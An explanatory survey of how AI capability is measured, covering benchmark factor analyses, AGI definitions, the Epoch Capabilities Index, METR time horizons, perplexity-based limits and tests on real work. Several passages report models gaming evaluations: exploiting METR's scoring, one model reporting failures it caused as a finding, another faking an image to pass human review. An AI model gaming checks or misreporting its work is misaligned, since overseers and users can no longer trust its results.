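The result for reasoning and knowledge is limited because it comes from a broad sample of models, which may make different skills look alike. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. If adults and toddlers compete at running and swimming, the two rankings will look very similar, because the adults will win both. The rankings will differ much more among Olympic athletes. The best AI models can likewise have different strengths, as Lee found for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing the labels.

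### Separating ability from size

Kearns (2025), who had also worked on the review of 445 papers, tried something similar in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and identifying the shape that a piece of code draws.

His statistical model explains each score in two steps. For a given language model, the adjusted score *xᵢ* on task *i* is

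*xᵢ* = *L*ᵢ₁*f*₁ + *L*ᵢ₂*f*₂ + … + *L*ᵢ₅*f*₅ + *eᵢ*

Here *f*₁ to *f*₅ are the language model's levels of five hidden abilities. Each *L* is the weight of one ability in the task. The error *eᵢ* covers anything peculiar to the task, such as confusing instructions. The second step links each ability to size:

*fₖ* = *wₖ* log(*n*) + *uₖ*

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *wₖ* is the effect of size on ability *k*, and *uₖ* is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in ability, and Kearns need not conclude that a model lacks an ability because it does badly on one task. Before fitting the equations, he adjusted the scores to allow for guessing and for slower progress near 100%.

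Kearns first fitted a simpler version, without the link to size, to the raw scores. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. It rose with size, and Kearns suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for size, though some researchers had interpreted such a factor as general ability. In his full model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The tasks that depended most on them suggested abilities such as simple counting, judging meaning, and keeping track of several steps.

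Adjusting the scores, rather than adding the link to size, seems to have caused this split. Kearns also fitted a version with the adjusted scores and no link to size, and its largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity but made the overall fit slightly worse. The three main abilities also still rose with size. The study is therefore weak evidence that general ability is an illusion.

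Kearns also tested whether the abilities could predict scores on a new task. He left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how the abilities related to the missing task. He then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for an existing method that doesn't separate out task-specific errors, and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone.

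The advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The advantage over predicting from size is more convincing, because both methods that used scores from other tasks did better on all 19 tasks. Scores on some tasks therefore do help predict scores on others. But all the tasks were multiple-choice questions from one collection, so the result doesn't establish that the scores predict anything outside that collection. The 4,395 models also provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Ilić and Gignac, who had studied the same leaderboard, cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

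### Competing definitions of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but researchers disagree about how to define it. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a chess program that needs millions of games to learn is less intelligent than a child who plays equally well after a hundred. Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure this efficiency. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out even the goal of each puzzle.

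Morris and colleagues instead proposed five levels of AGI, based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. At the third level, "Expert AGI", a system performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The papers introducing MMMU and MMLU-Pro, two popular benchmarks, present them as ways to track progress towards this level. Baack and colleagues object that the framework doesn't specify which adults or how many tasks. Without those details, nobody can say how far a one-point gain on MMLU-Pro moves a model towards expert level.

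The most detailed proposal is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of tests on people, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, which would have limited its total to 90% even with full marks on everything else.

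A profile like this shows where a model is weak, but the total score depends on how the abilities are weighted. If memory storage counted for 28% and each of the other abilities for 8%, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 46%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that although the theory is independent of AI, the choice of tests and weights is not, so researchers should disclose and justify those choices.

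The theory of human abilities may also fit AI poorly. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort language models' benchmark scores into the theory's abilities but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A statistical model with one general factor and one mixed factor for language and knowledge fit the scores better. They used ordinary benchmarks rather than Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, so this doesn't refute the definition, but it is a reason not to assume that AI abilities divide up as human ones do.

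Which model ranks first can depend on how intelligence is defined. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, even in the standard harness. Artificial Analysis' index combines tests of several kinds of work, and R&D World reported that Astra came third on it with 61 points, five behind Fable 5.1. Someone who equates intelligence with learning new skills could call Astra the leader, while someone who cares about performance across a range of tasks could prefer Fable 5.1.

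Neither test fully captures the definition behind it. Astra scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is also broad. Two broad measures can give different results for a small lead just because they include different tasks or combine them differently.

Different versions of ARC-AGI also show very different gaps between the same two models. In ARC Prize's *Results* table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on the first version, two points below OpenAI's GPT-6.2. On ARC-AGI-3 it scores 2.55%, while GPT-6.2 scores 100%. Top scores on ARC-AGI-3 quickly approached the maximum. Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and by November models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 97%.

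Few researchers would conclude from this that all three companies had built AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, responded to Astra's result in September in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called success on ARC-AGI "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI, and said he expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

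### Can prediction replace a definition?

A field can make progress without agreeing on definitions. People used thermometers for more than a century before physicists understood heat. The common tests of speech recognition didn't settle what it means to understand speech, but, according to Raji and colleagues, they let researchers check their ideas every hour instead of twice a year and make steady progress. On this view, an AI benchmark needs only to predict something people care about, and researchers don't have to agree first on what "reasoning" means.

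This is a good reply to anyone who would reject benchmarks until philosophers define intelligence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that what benchmarks can show depends on how well researchers justify the conclusions they draw from scores. But a benchmark may predict only a narrow range of results. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) accepts that scores often predict results on similar tests of the same task, but argues that they can't characterise broader capabilities, even in combination. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score isn't a direct predictor of automation.

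Prediction can also fail when circumstances change. The X-ray program predicted collapsed lungs well as long as the patients had chest drains. A benchmark might likewise predict how useful models are until labs train for it or customers use the models for something new. Knowing why a score predicts an outcome helps people judge when it will stop doing so.

Researchers could get better evidence by recording predictions in advance. They could use benchmark scores to predict how well new models will do a job outside the benchmark, such as handling insurance claims, and check whether these predictions are more accurate than ones based only on price or release date. If they aren't, the scores would be of little extra use to a buyer. If they remain more accurate as new models come out, the lack of an agreed definition would matter much less.

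To find out whether a one-point lead is useful, researchers would need to test many pairs of models that score about a point apart and count how often the higher scorer does the job better. If the lead carried no information, the higher scorer would win about half the time. If it won 55% of the time, researchers would need almost 800 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from chance.

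## Combined scales for measuring progress over years

A benchmark that separated the leading models of 2023 is usually too easy for the models of 2026, and almost every 2023 model would have scored near zero on one that is hard today. To follow progress over several years, researchers need a scale that stays useful for longer than individual tests. Epoch AI makes one by combining many benchmarks, while METR rates tasks by how long they take people. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that uses text for the model to predict instead of tasks.

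### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Examiners have a similar problem when they compare students who took different exams. They can estimate the students' abilities and the exams' difficulties together, a method called item response theory. Epoch AI uses it for the ECI and assumes that a model with capability *C* will on average score

*score* = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

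| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Models tested on more than one benchmark connect old benchmarks to new ones. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark, and the newest model scores 50% on a new one. A third model scores 80% on the old benchmark and 20% on the new one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts the third model 13.9 points above the old model and 13.9 points below the newest. The newest model is therefore about 28 points ahead of the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

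A faulty score can distort this chain. If the third model scored 80% on the old benchmark because some answers were in its training data, and its true level was 70%, the real gap between the old and newest models is only about 22 points. The actual index has 41 benchmarks and many more models, so one bad score distorts it much less. But if most newer models were trained on answers from the same benchmark, the errors will all inflate their scores and won't average out.

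Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once, along with how noisy each benchmark is. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes carry little information. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers helped write it. Google's models appear in the ranking, but Epoch AI holds full rights to the index.

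### Turning a lead into months

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, one point takes about 26 days.

The uncertainty in a score can be much larger than one point. Fable 5's 90% interval in the later table is 6.4 points wide, or five and a half months of progress. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in December 2024, the interval is almost 13 points wide, or about 11 months.

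Overlap between these intervals can overstate the uncertainty about which of two models is better. Each interval describes a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so two recent models may share much of their uncertainty. For example, if the scale above GPT-5 should be more stretched out, both models would move up. An interval for the difference between the two models would be a better guide.

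The formula can also convert a lead on a single benchmark into ECI points and days of progress. For scores near 50%, a lead of one percentage point on ARC-AGI corresponds to a fifth of an ECI point, or about five days. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, the same lead corresponds to half an ECI point, or 13 days. Near 95% on ARC-AGI, a lead of one percentage point represents more ability, a whole ECI point, but a few faulty questions can easily account for it.

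*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high. Five points is more than four months of progress at the usual rate, so this gain deserved a headline much more than Fable 5's one-point lead in June did. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up about a week later.

The number of days of progress that one point represents depends on which trend researchers use. By the end of November, Ivanov was citing an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year in the LessWrong post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. At that rate, one point represents 22 days. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the pace had almost doubled in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

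Claims that progress has accelerated also require a point to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. The size of an ECI point depends on the curve Epoch AI assumes, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others without changing the order of the models. This is a serious problem for comparing progress in 2023 with progress in 2026. It matters less for converting a current lead into days, because stretching the top of the scale would enlarge both the lead and the recent trend.

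### How much published scores move

Published scores can change whenever Epoch AI refits the index. GPT-6 Astra had 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the October newsletter by Mantell and Stewart. Other scores have moved too:

| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 | +3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 | +2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 162.5 | +1.5 |
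| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 161.7 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |

A three-point revision is larger than the gain from most new records. Reasoning models set twelve new records between o1-mini and Fable 5, with a median gain of about 2.2 points, and only two gains exceeded three points.

Revisions change leads less than scores, because the scores of closely ranked models often move in the same direction. Astra gained three points and Fable 5.1 gained two, so Astra's lead grew by only one point, from two to three. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro also changed by about one point, but that was enough to reverse their order. A three-point lead would probably have survived either revision.

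Comparing scores from different dates is riskier. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, matching Astra's original score, but by then the index had raised Astra's score to 169. Someone who compared the two announcements might have wrongly concluded that Google had caught up.

### What one number hides

Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. Lee reported these scores for the two leading models in September:

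| Scale | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 166 | 164 |
| Software | 164 | 167 |
| Mathematics | 170 | below 170 |

Astra's score of 170 was a record. Its mathematics and software scores differed by six points, which is three times its overall lead over Fable 5.1 and equals about five months of progress at the general trend.

The overall ranking therefore depends partly on which benchmarks are in the index. If Epoch AI added several software tests and no mathematics tests, Fable 5.1 would probably move closer to Astra without any change in either model. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, but people can reasonably disagree about the right mixture.

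Scores for a single subject also have problems, because they rest on fewer tests. According to Epoch AI, a model needs only two benchmark results between 5% and 95% in a subject to receive a score for that subject. Opus 5.5 and Astra tied at 171 on the cybersecurity score in October, and Mantell and Stewart warned that some models' cybersecurity scores came from only a few tests.

The ECI is harder to game than a single benchmark because a lab gains little by tuning for one test out of 41. But labs know which benchmarks Epoch AI uses, and a lab can raise its score by tuning for many of them without making a more useful model. One inflated result also affects a new model with only four or five results more than an older model with twenty. Epoch AI's own test runs help limit selective reporting, but they don't protect against training on material that resembles the tests.

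Labs have begun to use the method themselves. Anthropic has an internal version that uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, according to an online profile of Epoch AI. Private tests are harder for rivals to tune for, but outsiders can't check how well they measure ability. The two versions share few benchmarks, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### METR's time horizon

An ECI score of 166 means little to someone who doesn't follow AI. METR's "50% time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is easier to picture because it uses human working time. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model may finish those tasks in a few minutes, and the horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended.

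METR pays professionals to complete the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Where nobody has completed a task, METR uses an estimated time.

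The version of the test in use for most of 2026 had about 230 tasks, some of which take a person one second and others more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times. METR (2026) then fits a curve with the same shape as the ECI's:

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and *β* to the model's results, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. The main difference from the ECI is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need for it rather than on how well other models do.

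METR's risk report of May 2026 estimated that the best public models succeed on 50% of tasks that take about 12 hours and 80% of tasks that take about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those figures imply a *β* of about two thirds, so such a model would succeed on about 84% of one-hour tasks and 39% of 24-hour tasks. The 1.5-hour figure is therefore more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

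### Why the uncertainty is so wide

Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated their lengths instead of timing people on them.

METR's analysis of its own method found that ordinary decisions could change the estimate by hours. Restricting the test to private tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a small group of public tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR suspects that the model is just good at that type of task, and that the result shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

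Because of how the curve is fitted, a model could also improve at short tasks and receive a lower score. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count its occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without those failures, the software fitted a steeper curve, which crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

These changes look less dramatic in months, because time horizons have been growing exponentially. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an increase from *h*₁ to *h*₂ takes 3.6 × log₂(*h*₂/*h*₁) months:

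| Change in Opus 4.6's estimate | Hours | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Correction after first publication | 14.5 to 12 | 1.0 |
| Perfect results on tasks under 15 minutes | 12 to 9 | 1.5 |
| Private tasks only | 12 to 7.2 | 2.7 |
| Whole 95% interval | 5.3 to 66 | 13 |

A 20% difference between two models' horizons thus represents one month of progress, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Over several years, the same errors matter much less. A horizon that grows from five minutes to 12 hours has doubled about seven times, and halving or doubling the final estimate changes the number of doublings by only one.

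By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't use the results to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on additional evidence Anthropic had shared.

METR responded by adding much longer tasks. In its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon had reached about a human working week and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, growing from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes a little over six months. Astra came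 out about seven months after Opus 4.6, so the new value is consistent with the old one even though the tasks have changed.

Changing the tasks could have made new estimates incomparable with earlier ones. When METR moved to an expanded task set in January, it re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new horizons fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). This is reassuring about the overall trend, but the intervals are so wide that the test is not very demanding.

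### What the horizon leaves out

METR says that an eight-hour horizon on its chart doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in any job. Its human testers resemble new hires, who don't know the project and take longer than an experienced employee would. Its main tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and in METR's follow-up work models did substantially worse when people graded the whole result. But people often read the chart as a forecast of when AI will take over office work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople posting it with the suggestion that AI may soon replace much of the workforce.

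The November update included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of one working week on software tasks therefore doesn't apply to everything researchers do.

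*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis, argues that the data can't settle which growth curve is right, although METR had found in 2025 that exponential growth fitted much better than the two alternatives it tried. The choice of curve matters for forecasts several years ahead. Another of its criticisms is that METR ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Allowing for these differences changes the estimated horizons, but it mostly shifts the whole trend line, so forecast dates move by no more than about a year. With ordinary exponential growth, the re-analysis gave a doubling time of about 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate.

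The time horizon can become a target too. About 85% of the tasks in the 2026 version were private, which makes it hard to train on the answers. But labs train their models heavily on software problems that a computer can check, which are mostly what METR uses. This training could make the horizon grow faster than usefulness in other work, even if no lab is trying to raise it.

Models can also exploit the scoring. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR checks suspicious runs automatically and by hand before it publishes a horizon, so it can correct the cheating it finds. It will need to do more checking as the tasks get longer.

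### Perplexity

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and researchers can use their success at this as a measure in its own right. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, its error on that token is −ln *p*. The average error over *N* tokens is called the loss:

*loss* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values are better. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its loss is 0.92 and its perplexity is about 2.5, as if it had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens each time.

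*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that AI developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the methods behind modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On this view, benchmarks measure the many uses of that intelligence, while perplexity measures it more directly.

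According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures the loss on its internal source code, which it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column of the table below converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability |
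|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Under the proposal, labs would adopt common limits and not cross any of them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki later told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported.

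Perplexity avoids several weaknesses of benchmarks. It needs no answer key or judge, and it has no maximum of 100% for models to approach in a few months. Keeping the test text secret also protects it from contamination. But the result depends on which text the tester chooses. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it hasn't improved at anything else. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected measurement choices might explain part of the shape of OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text.

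The unit of loss, the token, can also change. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 250. The loss is 1.00 if its software splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.25 if it splits it into 200 longer ones, although the model predicts the whole passage equally well in both cases. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but a loss quoted without such a correction isn't comparable across models that split text differently.

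### Kaplan's figures and objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

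Models with the same loss can score very differently on a combined scale. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, the same loss of about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index. Epoch AI's public scale has a similar gap of 14 points between them, which is a year of progress at the current rate.

OpenAI's curve has the same problem over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over that time, the models' ECI scores rose from 126 to 153, so perplexity alone would have shown almost none of the progress. Perplexity has become more informative again since GPT-5.3, as OpenAI's first stage of training has started to improve quickly.

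Ivanov tried to measure how much progress perplexity misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the perplexity of their underlying models on new text. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts the ECI score from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, the ECI score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is about half the pace of the best open-weight scores, which rose by 13.3 points a year.

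If the same held for the leading labs, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that 19 open models may be a poor guide to closed ones. Labs that reached a limit would also move staff and computing power to the second stage of training, which could speed up the progress made there. Kaplan shares this concern and warns that scaling up reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". The large gains o1 made at the same loss are good evidence for his worry.

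OpenAI's use of code for its curve may be less of a problem than Ord feared, at least for comparisons across many models. Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, and the choice of text made little difference to his main result.

If agreed limits were based on perplexity, a lab near the limit would also have a reason to seek a worse score, whereas labs normally want better benchmark scores. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens. A real lab would need a subtler method, such as choosing test code that its model predicts poorly.

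Outsiders would currently struggle to compare progress between labs. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at one doesn't mean the same as 0.80 at the other. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the labs. Such evaluators could run every lab's underlying models on the same secret text and correct for how each model splits it into tokens. They would also need to test the finished models, since two of them can have the same loss even when one is a year of progress ahead of the other.

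## Tests on real work and the record of forecasts

A tester can find out whether a model can do a job by giving it part of the job and having people judge the result. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this with his own job in February 2026, and the AI agents he tried failed every task. He proposed picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve.

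### Epoch AI's own work

In October, Epoch AI expanded the idea into a larger test, the Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Six models each got roughly the context a new employee would have, plus a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the results by hand against the group's own standards, according to Epoch AI's author page for Kelly Hong.

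In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, each meeting 65% of the requirements on the graders' lists. That figure is not the share of tasks completed, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely complete the task. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it meets all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why a model can improve for a long time while completing almost no tasks and then become useful quite suddenly.

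Some of the failures were serious. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

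In November Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the ECI. None met the standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2, which had jumped five points on the index.

Eleven tasks with one attempt each are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. If a model's scores typically vary by 20 points from task to task, its average has a standard error of about six points. The graders also set the standard for their own and their colleagues' jobs, and another employer might accept rougher work.

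The test no longer includes making a basic chart. Epoch AI dropped that task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once models master it, the average score will stay below 100% however good the models become. The number of tasks removed would then measure progress better than the score.

### Paid freelance projects

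The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It consists of 240 freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animations and web applications, that paid professionals have already completed. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out in late 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, while Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is too large to be due to chance, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be.

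Better models account for only part of the rise. The newer models also ran in stronger harnesses, in which a second agent criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The testers allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and each of the other two $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Scale AI, which helped to develop the index and runs the human evaluations, sells evaluation services to AI labs.

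The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its results for four older models matched the human verdicts, then used it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. On one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software.

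The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the people did. An automatic grader can therefore be good enough to rank models while making AI look two or three times as useful as it is.

Agents have scored similarly low on other tests of professional work. The College Fix, a news site, reported that every agent scored below 25% on the Agents' Last Exam, a set of more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, and that none, including Fable 5, solved any task in the hardest group. These results are for models available in mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

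Results also depend on which occupations a test covers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which publishes the test, chose the fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable. It left out government and real estate, so the average score is of little use to a town council.

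### Code that a maintainer would accept

A change to a program can pass every test and still be poor work, for example because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR asked maintainers to review AI solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades an AI's changes by this stricter standard of whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's launch comparison, 49.1%. Both companies have an interest in the result, since Cognition sells a coding agent and Anthropic was advertising a new model. The score can't be compared with the 53.3% that GPT-6 Astra got on the earlier FrontierCode 1.1, because the test has changed.

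Even a change that a maintainer would merge may not have saved anyone time. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of how AI affects the time developers take. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

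That result is now out of date because the developers mostly used models from the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 generation, which are several generations old. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

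METR thought the real benefit was probably larger. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study and others withheld the tasks they most wanted its help with. Unbiased trials therefore become harder to run as the tools become more useful. The first trial's finding about self-assessment is probably more lasting, because people who say AI saves them time may be wrong about how much.

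### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
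|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of better models. This could bias the result in either direction, because people who learn what agents are good at will give them more suitable tasks, but people who come to trust them will also give them harder ones.

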